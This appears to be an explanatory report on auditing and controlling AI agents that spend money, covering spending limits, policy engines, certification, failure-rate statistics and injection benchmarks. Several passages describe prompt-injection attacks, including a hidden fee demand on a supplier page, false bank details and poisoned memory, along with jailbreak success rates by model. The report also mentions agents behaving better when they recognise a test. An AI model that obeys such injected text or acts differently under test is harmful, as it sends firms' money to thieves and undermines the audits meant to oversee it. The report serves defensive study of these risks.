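# Audits before deployment and controls at run time for AI agents that handle money

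## What a transacting agent is and where its payments can be checked

A transacting agent is a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) that can start payments or trades without a person carrying out each step. Such agents order office supplies, pay for data and computing time, and buy and sell shares. Anyone who gives an agent access to money can check it at two times. A pre-deployment audit examines the agent, its code and its permissions before it starts work, and produces a dated finding. A runtime control is any mechanism that acts while the agent is working, such as a limit, an approval step or a monitor. An auditor may have weeks but has to guess what situations the agent will meet, while a runtime control can check the actual payment but often has only a second or two to stop it.

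Software that only recommends a purchase or a trade is not a transacting agent, because a person still has to make the payment. A conventional trading program is not one either. It moves money on its own, but it follows a fixed rule, such as selling when a share drops below $50. An engineer can read that rule and work out what the program will do at any price, but nobody can do this for a language model, which takes in free text and may respond differently to two wordings of the same request.

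*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce by AI agents, uses a narrower definition. Its "autonomous financial agent" holds assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions itself, deals with outside systems such as payment networks and exchanges, and needs no human approval for each transaction. The last condition excludes what the survey calls co-pilot systems, where a person confirms every action. It would also exclude some of the best-known products of 2026, in which the agent finds the goods, fills in the checkout and waits for the user to approve the payment on a phone. There is good reason to include these products, because the user's approval is itself a control, and how well it works depends on whether someone who sees a short summary of the agent's work would notice a bad payment.

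The survey distinguishes four levels of autonomy:

- **Level 0, advisory.** The agent analyses and recommends, and people take every action.
- **Level 1, supervised.** The agent proposes transactions and executes types that people have approved in advance, within strict limits. People decide the exceptions.
- **Level 2, delegated.** The agent executes a broad range of transactions within policy constraints, and people review its work periodically.
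- **Level 3, fully autonomous.** The agent manages a portfolio or a financial operation, and people set only the high-level goals and constraints.

The levels describe an agent's permissions, not its ability. The same model can work at Level 0 in one firm and Level 2 in another, and changing a setting is enough to move it between levels. An audit of an agent at Level 1 therefore doesn't cover the same agent with looser limits.

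Such agents were in use by 2026, some only as previews. Ramp's *Agent Cards* are single-use card numbers that a firm's agent requests at the moment of purchase. Mercury also offers businesses a card for agents. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* reports that a person has to create the card and that the agent cannot raise its own limit. Anthropic announced Claude Duet on 21 October, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s New AI Agent Purchases Business Supplies* (2026). It buys office supplies and advertising for small firms with a virtual card from the payment company Stripe, and the owner approves each purchase, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet*. In July an agent found a supplier, ordered a product sample and paid for it within limits that the business had set. The Paypers' *Visa and Lianlian complete first B2B agentic transaction*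 calls this the first live transaction of its kind between businesses, though a single sample order is a demonstration and gives no evidence of volume. For consumers, ChatGPT Wallet launched in November, as Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reported. Robinhood offers share-trading agents to millions of users, according to Roberts's *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026). Cloudflare has announced agent wallets with spending controls, but InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) reports that little of the product was live in August. Visa expects that people will still approve most purchases by agents at first, Fortune (2026) reported.

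### A purchasing agent and its limits

Suppose a firm uses an agent to buy its everyday supplies. The agent makes about 100 payments a week, averaging $40, so it normally spends about $4,000 a week. The firm has set two fixed spending limits, which software outside the model enforces. No single payment may exceed $200, and the total may not exceed $5,000 in any seven days. At each request, the software adds up the payments from the last seven days rather than restarting the count every Monday.

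Within these limits the agent pays without asking anyone. It decides what to buy, and from whom, by reading supplier web pages and e-mails, mostly written by people outside the firm. This puts it at Level 2. If the firm limited it to a fixed list of goods and had a manager decide everything else, it would be closer to Level 1.

In a normal week, about $1,000 of the weekly limit goes unused, and the cap on a single payment is five times the average payment. The firm has good reason to leave this slack, since a printer may break or a price may rise. But a thief or a faulty agent could use the same slack, and neither limit would refuse the payments.

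### The path of one payment

Suppose the office manager asks the agent to reorder printer paper. The payment goes through eight steps.

The purchase begins with the instruction, a sentence or two in plain language, which is added to the standing instructions the firm wrote when it set up the agent. The agent then gathers material such as product pages, a price list and perhaps an e-mail in which the supplier announces new packaging. The model receives all of this as text and decides what to buy, from which supplier and at what price. Before any money moves, the model has to produce a tool call, a structured request to another program with fields for things like the payee and the amount. Errors can occur at this step even when the decision is sound. Mao and colleagues mention encoding errors and mistakes in converting units. An agent might settle on $38 but enter 3,800, the figure in cents,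 in a field that expects dollars. The $200 cap would catch that mistake, but not an order for four boxes when the manager meant four packets.

The tool call goes to a policy engine, which compares the requested payment with written rules and returns allow, deny or ask a person. The engine is ordinary code and does not consider the model's reasons for the purchase. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, the engine runs eight checks in a fixed order. It carries out the last check and reserves the amount in the budget as a single step, with no other request processed in between. Without that reservation, two requests for $150 that arrived together could both pass when only $200 of the week's budget remained, and the agent would spend $300. *AESP* also lets a payment through if any one of an agent's active policies permits it, so a forgotten rule that once allowed $1,000 for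 furniture could override the $200 cap.

An allowed request still needs a signature or credential that outside parties will accept. Philips (2026), an engineer at Lead Bank giving his own opinion rather than the bank's, argues for a wallet that keeps the signing keys out of the agent's process and applies the firm's rules before money moves. The agent can then request a payment but cannot make one by itself. For card payments, a narrow credential can also limit what the agent can pay. A card number from Ramp works at one merchant, up to the requested amount, and expires after the first authorisation or after 12 hours, whichever comes first. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard from Stripe and OpenAI for purchases by agents, ties permission to pay to a particular checkout session, merchant, maximum amount, currency and expiry time (*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, 2026).

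The payment then reaches the payment rail, the system that carries the money, such as a card network, a bank transfer or a blockchain. On a card network, the supplier submits the card number, and the company that issued the card approves or declines the charge. A firm can also take part in this decision. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes a scheme that sends the details of each charge to the firm's own server. The server has two seconds by default to answer, after which the card's default rules decide.

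The last step is settlement, when a payment becomes final on its rail. For these cards, settlement usually happens one or two days after authorisation, and the amount can change in between. In one of Stripe's examples, a merchant gets authorisation for $75 but settles $92. If software checks a limit only at authorisation, the payment can therefore settle slightly above it.

The order of the steps varies. An agent that shops through a browser may hold a card number before it has chosen anything, in which case the firm's rules run only when the charge arrives. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes how, in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a user who will be away signs a mandate, a cryptographic record of what the agent may buy. The agent puts together the purchase later.

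| Step | What an audit can examine beforehand | What a runtime control can still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Who may give the agent orders; how it handles vague or forbidden ones in tests | An order from someone without authority |
| Material read | Which sites and mailboxes the agent can open; its responses to sample pages, including hostile ones | A visit to an unlisted site; text that a filter recognises as an attack |
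| Model decision | Behaviour in test runs | A plan that a second, separate check finds at odds with the instruction |
| Tool call | Which tools the agent has; the code that handles amounts and payees | A call to a forbidden tool, or one with a malformed amount |
| Policy engine | The rules and the code, in full | Any payment that breaks a written rule |
| Signing | Where the keys are and which programs can reach them | Any payment at all, if the signer withholds the signature |
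| Payment rail | The settings on the card or account | A card charge, until the issuer approves it; on a blockchain, very little |
| Settlement | Refund and dispute terms | Nothing, though a card dispute may recover the money |

An auditor can check the policy engine and the signing step most thoroughly because both run on ordinary code. The auditor can read every rule and would have a fair chance of finding the forgotten furniture policy. The model's decisions can't be checked by reading rules, so the auditor can only test the agent on sample material and count the results. The samples can't include every page the agent will open next month, because some of those pages don't exist yet.

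Runtime controls are strong at the policy engine and at signing if the agent has no other way to pay, because every payment must then pass through both. But controls at these points lack context. For example, a policy engine receives the same request to pay a paper supplier $38 whether the firm is out of paper or has plenty.

### Prompt injection

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads together as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection is text in a page, e-mail or message that exploits this to make an agent follow it as an instruction. For example, a supplier's page might include a note, in white text on a white background so that people don't see it, saying that new customers must first pay a $180 verification fee to a certain account. If the purchasing agent obeys the note, the payment is under the $200 cap and, in a normal week, within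 the weekly limit.

Mao and colleagues list other places where attackers can hide such text, including news articles, the names and descriptions of crypto tokens, and messages from other agents. They also note that attackers have a motive, because they can profit directly from misdirecting a trade or payment. Some agents keep a memory between sessions, and an entry planted there can influence purchases long after the agent read the page.

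One defence against hostile web pages is to check and approve actions outside the model that does the task. Duet's approval request, and an automated check of whether each action fits what the user wanted, both run outside that model, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). Content the agent reads therefore cannot approve a purchase. A hostile page may still lead the agent to propose a bad purchase, and then the owner or the automated check has to recognise it.

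### Reversible and final payments

How much a missed attack costs depends partly on the payment rail. A firm can still dispute a card payment after it has settled, though it may lose. Under Stripe's rules, the dispute goes to the card network only once the firm submits it, and it expires if the firm has not submitted it within 110 days of the transaction clearing. A transfer on a public blockchain normally offers no comparable process. Once the network has confirmed the transfer, there is no card issuer to take the money back, and the firm depends on the payee to return it. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (2026) lists recourse among the things such systems give up in exchange for payments that anyone can verify and software can control.

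Suppose the purchasing agent pays the $180 fee to each of five fake suppliers on a Monday, $900 in total, and a bookkeeper notices on Thursday. If the agent paid by card, the firm can file five disputes and may recover some or all of the money. If it paid in stablecoins, which are crypto tokens that hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, the money is probably gone, even though the bookkeeper noticed just as quickly.

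On a rail where payments are final, checks can prevent a loss only before the payment leaves the firm, and signing is usually the last chance to make them. Under *AESP*'s budget rule, once a signed transaction has left the signing component, the engine keeps the amount reserved even if no payment has appeared, because the agent could still broadcast the transaction.

Agents still use blockchain rails because they suit software that buys from other software. With x402, a protocol that Coinbase started, a web server answers a request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. Mao and colleagues note that the buyer doesn't need an existing billing relationship with the seller.

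Existing products keep agents away from some payments that are hard to recover. Ramp blocks agent purchases from securities brokers, betting businesses and sellers of near-cash products, and Duet is not allowed to trade securities or move money between bank accounts even if the user approves, Help Net Security reports.

Other designers want to make payments easier to undo on rails where they are normally final. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) proposes holds, cancellations and refunds for stablecoin payments, modeled on online shops, which commonly reserve goods for a limited time and complete the sale only when the goods ship. *RAILS* (2026) keeps a settlement provisional until the conditions for finality are met. Such a hold helps the firm only if somebody notices the problem before the hold ends.

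## Pre-deployment audits: what they test and what a pass shows

Before a firm deploys an agent, auditors try to find out which bad payments it would make and how often, whereas refunds and card disputes help only after a bad payment has been made. Auditors have four main methods, and a thorough audit uses more than one.

Behavioural testing is the most direct kind of audit. Testers give the agent tasks in a safe copy of its working environment and count how often it does something wrong. Some tasks are ordinary, such as reordering paper. In red-teaming, the testers act as attackers, for example by hiding a demand for a verification fee in a supplier's web page.

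A security review examines the software around the model. The reviewer reads the code, settings and permissions to find out which tools the agent can call, where the keys are stored and who can raise a limit. These findings are more certain than counts from a sample of tests. If the code that adds up the week's payments leaves out pending ones, the $5,000 limit is faulty no matter how well the model behaves.

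Banks also practise model validation, in which people who did not build a model check it before the bank relies on it. The US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, asked validators to examine the theory behind a model, compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it. This suits a credit-scoring model, because the bank can later see whether the borrower repaid. It fits a purchasing agent less well, because the agent produces a sequence of actions with no equation behind them to examine. Separating the roles is easier to apply to agents. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities, and its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft, would keep testing and audit separate from development.

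### Certification against a standard

An auditor can also compare an agent, and the firm's procedures for running it, with a published list of requirements. One such list is AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB in July 2026, reproduces the requirements. A firm has to run its own tests before it deploys the agent or makes changes that need formal approval. Outside experts have to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months by trying to make it take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or decide things outside its remit. Adversarial testing, including prompt injection, should take place at least quarterly. The certificate lasts 12 months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells customer-service agents. In the three months between tests,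 the purchasing agent would make about 1,300 payments totalling $52,000.

The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. AIUC's team first looks for gaps in the applicant's policies and safeguards and helps to close them. AIUC then runs the technical tests, an accredited outside auditor examines the evidence, and AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate. Schellman, an audit firm, says it only assesses and gives no advice. That keeps the auditor independent of the work to close the gaps, but AIUC writes the standard, helps applicants to meet it, tests them and issues the certificate.

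AIUC, which discloses its commercial interest, says that a certificate normally indicates that a system meets listed criteria and doesn't guarantee safety, so the criteria matter. Under AIUC-1, human approval of sensitive tool calls is a supplemental control, which an applicant may leave out. A certified purchasing agent could therefore make every payment without human approval.

### The steps of an audit

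Suppose the firm commissions an audit before it lets the purchasing agent spend real money. The auditor begins with the scope, which should include everything that can affect a payment, such as the model version, the standing instructions, the mailbox, any stored memory, the card settings and the people who can change them. AIUC uses the term "operating envelope" for the goals, tools, counterparties and limits within which a firm has approved an agent to work. It argues that testing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a particular deployment is under control. This seems right, since two firms could use the same model while only one keeps its card credentials in a file that the agent can open.

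The auditor then lists the threats and writes down what would count as a failure for each. The list for this agent might include a fake verification fee, an e-mail with false new bank details, a duplicate invoice and a $600 order that the agent splits into three to stay under the cap. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of security tests for financial agents, bases its list on patterns of real regulatory violations. Its 107 vulnerabilities include ways to get around permission checks, obtain fraudulent approvals and hide actions from the logs.

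For ordinary test cases, the auditor can sample the firm's past orders and the supplier pages behind them. Hostile cases take more work. In FinVault, finance and security specialists wrote an initial attack for each vulnerability, a language model varied the wording and setting, and specialists checked the results. The set also includes 107 harmless requests. An audit needs some harmless requests because a useless agent that refused every payment would pass every attack test.

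The agent works through the inputs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with imitation money and accounts. A crude sandbox returns scripted replies to the agent's tool calls, so testers can judge only what the agent wrote. FinVault's sandboxes have databases that the agent can change, along with permission checks and logs. For the purchasing agent, it would make sense to run the tests both without the policy engine, to see which payments the model would attempt, and with it, to see which of them would go through.

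To grade a run, the auditor examines the resulting payments and the trace, which is the ordered record of the agent's actions. AIUC recommends such records over the model's own explanation of its reasoning, which may not match the steps it took. But the criteria for passing can be too simple. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews five sets of injection tests and criticises four for relying mainly on yes-or-no checks, such as whether a certain function call occurred. Suppose a hostile page tells the agent to send $180 to a certain account. An agent that ignored the demand but, influenced by the page, bought paper at twice the normal price would pass a check for that transfer.

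After the developers repair the faults, the auditor has to test again with new inputs, because the developers may have fixed only the examples they saw. A change to the standing instructions can also alter behaviour that was fine before, so clean trials from before the repair may not show how the new version behaves.

The report records the date, the exact configuration, the tests and their results, any remaining faults, and the changes that would require another assessment. AIUC's list of such changes includes a new model version, new tools, different data sources and higher transaction limits. The firm needn't repeat the whole assessment if it can show which parts a change doesn't affect. Raising the single-payment cap from $200 to $500 would require new tests of the limit and of what a successful attack could cost.

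### What a clean result shows

If an agent makes no wrong payments in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

Let p be the probability of a wrong payment in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

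(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If an agent completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one audit in 20 would come out clean. The bound is a ceiling rather than an estimate, and the firm can't tell from a clean audit whether its agent fails 0.3% of the time or never. At 100 payments a week, a 0.3% rate would mean an average of about one wrong payment every three weeks.

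| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong payments at that rate, with 100 payments a week |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 a week |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3 a week, or about 16 a year |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 1.6 a year |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | About one in 19 years |

A developer would need the 300,000 trials in the last row to support a claim that the agent gets only one payment in 100,000 wrong. The purchasing agent would take 58 years to make that many payments. A computer can run the trials much faster, but someone also has to write varied inputs and grade the results.

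A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the auditor would need roughly 1,580 trials, with no second failure, to get back to 0.3%. If the developer instead adjusts the instructions and starts a new count of 1,000 after each failure, a clean round may eventually occur by chance. For an agent with a true failure rate of 0.3%, and changes that fix nothing, each round has about a 5% chance of coming out clean. By the 14th round, the developer has an even chance of having had at least one clean result.

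The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. An auditor who runs the agent 20 times on each of 50 supplier pages has 1,000 runs, but if the page largely determines what the agent does, they provide little more evidence than 50 independent trials. The bound is then about 6%. If a report gives only the number of runs, readers can't tell which bound applies. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, says that its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories for AIUC-1 certification. That averages about 417 tests per category, and a perfect score on 417 independent tests would give a bound of about 0.7% for that category.

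Most importantly, the test inputs have to be drawn in the same way as the real ones. Suppose one real payment in 100 involves a hostile page, and the agent obeys half of those pages. Its failure rate in use is 0.5%, or one wrong payment every two weeks. If the auditor's 1,000 trials used only honest pages, the agent could pass all of them and the 0.3% bound would be wrong. This difference between tested and real inputs is called input shift. A model that recognises a test and behaves better in it causes a similar error. Attacks have no stable failure rate to estimate, because an attacker who finds a page that works can use it again the next day.

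### Results from injection tests

Researchers have built several public sets of tests for prompt injection. AgentDojo, published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024, was an early set that gave agents realistic tasks with tools. It has 16 banking tasks, which AgentDojo presents as a sample rather than a complete benchmark. If the tasks are treated as 16 independent trials, a perfect score would leave a 95% upper bound of 17% on the failure rate.

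*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) extended the set to 48 banking tasks. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, tasks that involved transfers and payments were less susceptible to attack than some others. Attacks that resembled the user's real task tended to work better. Two defences, a detector for injected text and a filter on the agent's tools, reduced successful attacks to almost none, but the detector also made the agent worse at its legitimate work. A tool filter would probably help the purchasing agent less, because that agent needs the payment tool for nearly everything it does.

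According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, AgentDojo and four later or similar test sets share two weaknesses. All five use template attacks, which are fixed pieces of text that the testers insert without adapting them to the task. They also use only direct tasks, in which the agent doesn't have to work out what to do from the material it reads. The purchasing agent regularly has to do so. If a supplier writes that an item is out of stock and suggests another, the agent has to take the message into account. A thief would write this kind of message about the paper the agent wants to buy. Attacks that resemble the task tend to work better, so scores from template attacks probably make agents look safer than they are.

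Some tests resemble fraud more closely but cover only a small part of an agent's work. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) sets up customer-service situations in ten domains, where a customer injects a message to seek financial gain. It grades only the agent's first reply, so an agent that refused at first but gave in after three more messages would pass.

FinVault, from January 2026, follows agents through whole financial workflows. Yang and colleagues tried eight attack techniques on each of the 107 vulnerabilities, 856 attacks in all, against ten models. The results for five of the models were:

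| Model | Attacks that succeeded, all areas | Attacks that succeeded, payments | Vulnerabilities that at least one technique exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 41.1% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 21.4% | 57.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 20.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 26.2% |

These models date from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a firm would install today. The gap between the columns should stay relevant for longer. Claude-Haiku-4.5 had the lowest overall rate, with about one attack in 15 succeeding. But an attacker can try all eight techniques, and at least one of them worked on more than a quarter of the vulnerabilities. If successes had been independent, that share would have been about 43%. The lower actual share suggests that successes cluster on certain weak points. For the same reason,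 an auditor learns less from repeated runs on similar inputs than from the same number of independent runs.

The payments column is based on 14 vulnerabilities and 112 attacks, so the 6.2% for Claude-Sonnet-4.5 means seven attacks succeeded. Half of FinVault's attacks are jailbreaks, which try to talk a model out of its rules with devices such as role play. Jailbreaks usually come from whoever instructs the agent, but the purchasing agent is mainly at risk from what it reads. Yang and colleagues also tested separate safety models that screen for attacks. The ones that caught more attacks also raised more false alarms on legitimate requests.

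Even a test set with good attacks may leave out those specific to finance. *SoK* concludes that general sets such as AgentDojo and ASB (Agent Security Bench) omit the finance-specific attacks in its own list, which include payments split to stay below a reporting threshold and slow manipulation of the prices an agent relies on. It finds that two newer financial test sets, TraderBench and CAIA, have more realistic attackers but still don't fully cover trust between agents or breaches of financial rules. Slow attacks are especially hard for an auditor to catch. If a supplier raises the price of paper by 1% a week, the price will be two-thirds higher after a year, but each purchase would look normal in a test.

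### The record of smart-contract audits

Audits of AI agents are too new to have much of a track record. There is a longer record for audits of smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money by fixed rules. Their owners have commissioned audits for years, often publish the reports, and can rarely keep a large theft secret. Smart contracts are also easier to audit than agents, because they always respond the same way to the same input in the same circumstances.

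*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compares 23,818 published findings from 22 audit firms with 218 attacks between January 2022 and March 2026. In 105 of the attacks (48%), which account for about 55% of the $7.76 billion lost, the victim had at least one public audit. Stolen keys and phishing caused 44% of all losses but hardly appear among the auditors' findings. In the largest case, the crypto exchange Bybit lost over $1.4 billion in February 2025 after phishers deceived the people who had to approve changes to its wallet contract. Auditors had examined the contract but not the interface the approvers used.

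In *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset*, Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović (2026) collected 135 attacks from the first half of 2026, mostly on decentralised finance (DeFi), financial services that run on smart contracts. They found an earlier public audit for 68 of them and checked what each audit had covered. In 46 of the 68, the attack exploited something outside the scope of every audit they could find. In 20 it exploited something that an auditor had examined, and in 2 the evidence was inconclusive.

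The 46 attacks outside scope account for 94.4% of the money lost in all 68 attacks. Without two thefts of nearly $300 million each, that share falls to 72.1%. The routes were often ordinary. One attack used a signing key for the Taiko bridge, which transfers assets between blockchains. Another used a third-party script on the website of Polymarket, a prediction market.

Where the attack fell within scope, the most relevant audit had a median age of 18 months. But out-of-date reports don't explain every miss. Three of the 20 projects had an audit less than six months old, and for two of those, Gattermayer and colleagues could verify exactly which version of the code the auditors had reviewed.

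Neither dataset counts the projects that nobody attacked, so we can't tell from the 48% how much difference audits make. If Beyer's 218 attacks were spread among 1,000 projects and 800 of those had audits, attackers would have hit about 13% of the audited projects and 57% of the rest, which would look like strong protection. If only 200 had audits, attackers would have hit about 53% of the audited projects and 14% of the rest. Even knowing the true proportion of audited projects wouldn't settle the question, because projects that hold more money probably attract both more auditors and more thieves.

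Beyer judges that audits are effective within a narrow scope, and his figures give this some support. Logic errors, poor code quality and weak input checks make up 37.6% of audit findings but only 3.8% of losses. This could be because developers repaired the faults that auditors reported, or because such faults were rarely worth exploiting. Beyer and two of the three people who compiled the 2026 dataset work for firms that sell audits, and those firms benefit from the finding that most losses came from things auditors had not agreed to check. In the 2026 dataset, a single person classified the scope of each case, with no second coder for comparison.

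Still, the pattern is specific enough to help whoever sets the scope of the purchasing agent's audit. An audit that covered only the model and its instructions would leave out the card credentials, the mailbox login, the screen where a manager approves exceptions, and the administrator account that can change the limits. Some of the largest smart-contract losses came through parts like these.

### Faults that no limit repairs

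A spending limit works only if every payment has to pass through it, so a firm that skips audits because they leave this much uncertain can't always rely on tight limits instead. *SoK* cites OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, as an example of a design in which the model directly controls a digital wallet's private keys or has authority to sign with them. In such a design, an injected instruction can make the agent sign a transfer itself.

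Suppose the purchasing agent paid from a wallet with $40,000 in it and could read the key. One hostile e-mail could lead it to sign away the whole balance. Neither the $200 cap nor a $50 cap would prevent this, because the transfer would never reach the policy engine. The remedy, as Philips argues, is to keep the key out of the agent's reach, and *SoK* treats this separation as a hard requirement. A reviewer can find the fault without running any trials, by listing the programs that have access to the key.

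Auditors can also test whether the runtime controls work. They can request a payment of $201 and see whether the engine refuses it. They can send two requests at the same time that together exceed the week's budget, or look for a forgotten rule that overrides the cap. They can ask a staff member to stop the agent and then time how long payments continue. AIUC recommends testing whether staff can pause an agent, and under its standard the configuration of payment limits is evidence for the auditor to inspect.

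Tests like these don't need thousands of runs, because the auditor can aim at the edges of each written rule. If the limit is $200, one payment of $201 that goes through shows a fault. A few dozen passes don't show that the rules hold for every possible sequence of requests; showing that would take a mathematical proof. But the tests take little effort, and the firm can repeat them whenever someone changes a rule.

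## Why behaviour that depends on inputs weakens an audit result

The code that enforces the $200 cap works the same way whatever the agent has read, but the model's decisions vary with its inputs. With the same instructions and tools, the purchasing agent may pay correctly after reading one supplier's page and wrongly after reading another's. The bound from a clean audit therefore holds only for inputs like the ones the auditor tested.

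Let x be the input, everything the model receives before it decides on a payment, including the instruction, pages and e-mails, stored memory, replies from its tools and its own earlier output. Let f(x) be the probability that the agent makes a wrong payment when it receives x. The auditor estimates the average of f(x) over the test inputs, but the firm's losses depend on the average over the live inputs. If both sets of inputs come from the same source in the same proportions, the averages agree, apart from chance. With input shift, they can differ greatly even though the agent's behaviour, f, hasn't changed.

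Auditors can reduce the difference between test inputs and real ones by testing on realistic material, but they can't remove it. Sheahan (2026) writes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, that some failures appear only when models are exposed to the full range of real use, however much testing came before.

### From 0.3% to 0.9% with the same agent

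Suppose the purchasing agent has completed 1,000 clean trials on honest supplier pages, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. Call the failure rate on honest material r0 and the failure rate on hostile material r1. If a share q of live payments involves hostile material, the overall failure rate is:

R = (1 − q) × r0 + q × r1

For illustration, let r0 be 0.3%, the highest value the audit allows. Let 2% of live payments involve hostile material, and let 30% of those attacks succeed. Then:

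R = 0.98 × 0.3% + 0.02 × 30% = 0.294% + 0.6% = 0.894%

The failure rate in use is about 0.9%, three times the audited bound, although nobody has changed the agent. At 100 payments a week, the firm would see about 46 wrong payments a year instead of 16.

The financial loss grows faster than the failure rate. If an honest mistake costs the average payment of $40, the audited bound corresponds to an expected loss of $12 a week. But a thief can ask for $200, the most the cap allows. At the live failure rate, honest mistakes would still cost about $12 a week and successful attacks would add $120, for a total of about $132, or 11 times the loss at the audited bound.

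Other values give a wide range of results, all for an agent with the same clean audit:

| Share of payments involving hostile material | Overall failure rate if 10% of attacks succeed | If 30% succeed | If 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.35% | 0.45% | 0.55% |
| 2% | 0.49% | 0.89% | 1.29% |
| 10% | 1.27% | 3.27% | 5.27% |

More trials on honest pages would hardly help. If the auditor ran 10,000 of them without a failure, r0 would be at most 0.03%, but R would still be 0.63%, because two-thirds of the wrong payments came from the hostile 2%. A few hostile trials would help much more. An agent with a true r1 of 30% has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing 20 independent hostile trials. If it completed 100 without a failure, the upper bound on r1 would be 3%, and R would be at most about 0.35% if both this bound and the earlier bound on r0 held.

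That is a good reason to put hostile pages in every audit, but the 3% applies only to attacks like the ones the auditor tried. For an untested kind of attack, r1 could be anything up to 100%, and R could reach 2.3% with the same 2% of hostile payments. The auditor also can't measure q by testing, because it depends on how many people try to cheat the firm.

### Hostile text and corrupted memory

An attack's success rate can depend heavily on where the agent encounters it. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested agents that carry out crypto transactions, using four models from 2024 and 2025. Against the strongest model, plain prompt injection almost never succeeded, but attacks succeeded 55.1% of the time when the false material was in the agent's memory.

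An auditor who tried only the plain injections would have estimated that r1 was near zero. If corrupted memory then influenced 2% of the purchasing agent's payments, the agent's overall failure rate would be about 1.4%. Memory also makes it unsafe to treat q as a steady share of payments, because q might be zero for months and then jump. A hostile page affects the purchases for which the agent reads it, but a false entry about a supplier's bank details could affect every later payment to that supplier.

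Standing instructions that warned the agents about suspicious content worked well against plain injection but much less well against corrupted memory. Additional training did better. When Patlan and colleagues trained a smaller open model to resist memory attacks, the number that succeeded on single-step tasks fell from 103 of 121 to 2. This is good evidence about those 121 attacks, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapt to a defence can still defeat it after it has passed fixed tests.

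### New conditions and model updates

Inputs can also change without an attack. Suppose the auditor tests the purchasing agent while paper is plentiful, and a shortage begins two months later. Suppliers start to ask for deposits, limit order sizes and offer substitutes. If the agent did well in the tests by choosing the cheapest seller with stock, it may now choose one that nobody at the firm has heard of.

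Some evidence on how much changing conditions alter a model's answers comes from politics. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same items repeatedly in the weeks before the US midterm elections, when some of them could read the news through web search. For most chatbots, scores of presidential actions taken 25 days apart differed only slightly more, on average, than scores taken one day apart. Scores for a minority of items changed much more, and an average over all items would understate those changes. The experiment can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of changes to the chatbots themselves. Mistral's chatbot shifted the most, mostly because of a single change to its system mid-month.

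A change of that kind alters f, the agent's behaviour on a given input, so the agent can fail on pages that it handled correctly in the audit. The effect can be large. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

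The test inputs mattered here too. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite. It would therefore have scored about 2% on a test of only primes and nearly 100% on a test of only composite numbers.

OpenAI offered the March and June versions separately, so developers could tell them apart. Some other changes are *silent updates*, which are changes to a system's behaviour that the provider doesn't publicly link to a named version and a date. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but only two published a central list of which dated version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the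 model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

Even an announced update can leave an audit report ambiguous. In August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version, under the same name, in Codex and ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). If an audit report gives only the name GPT-5.6 Sol, readers can't tell which version the auditor tested.

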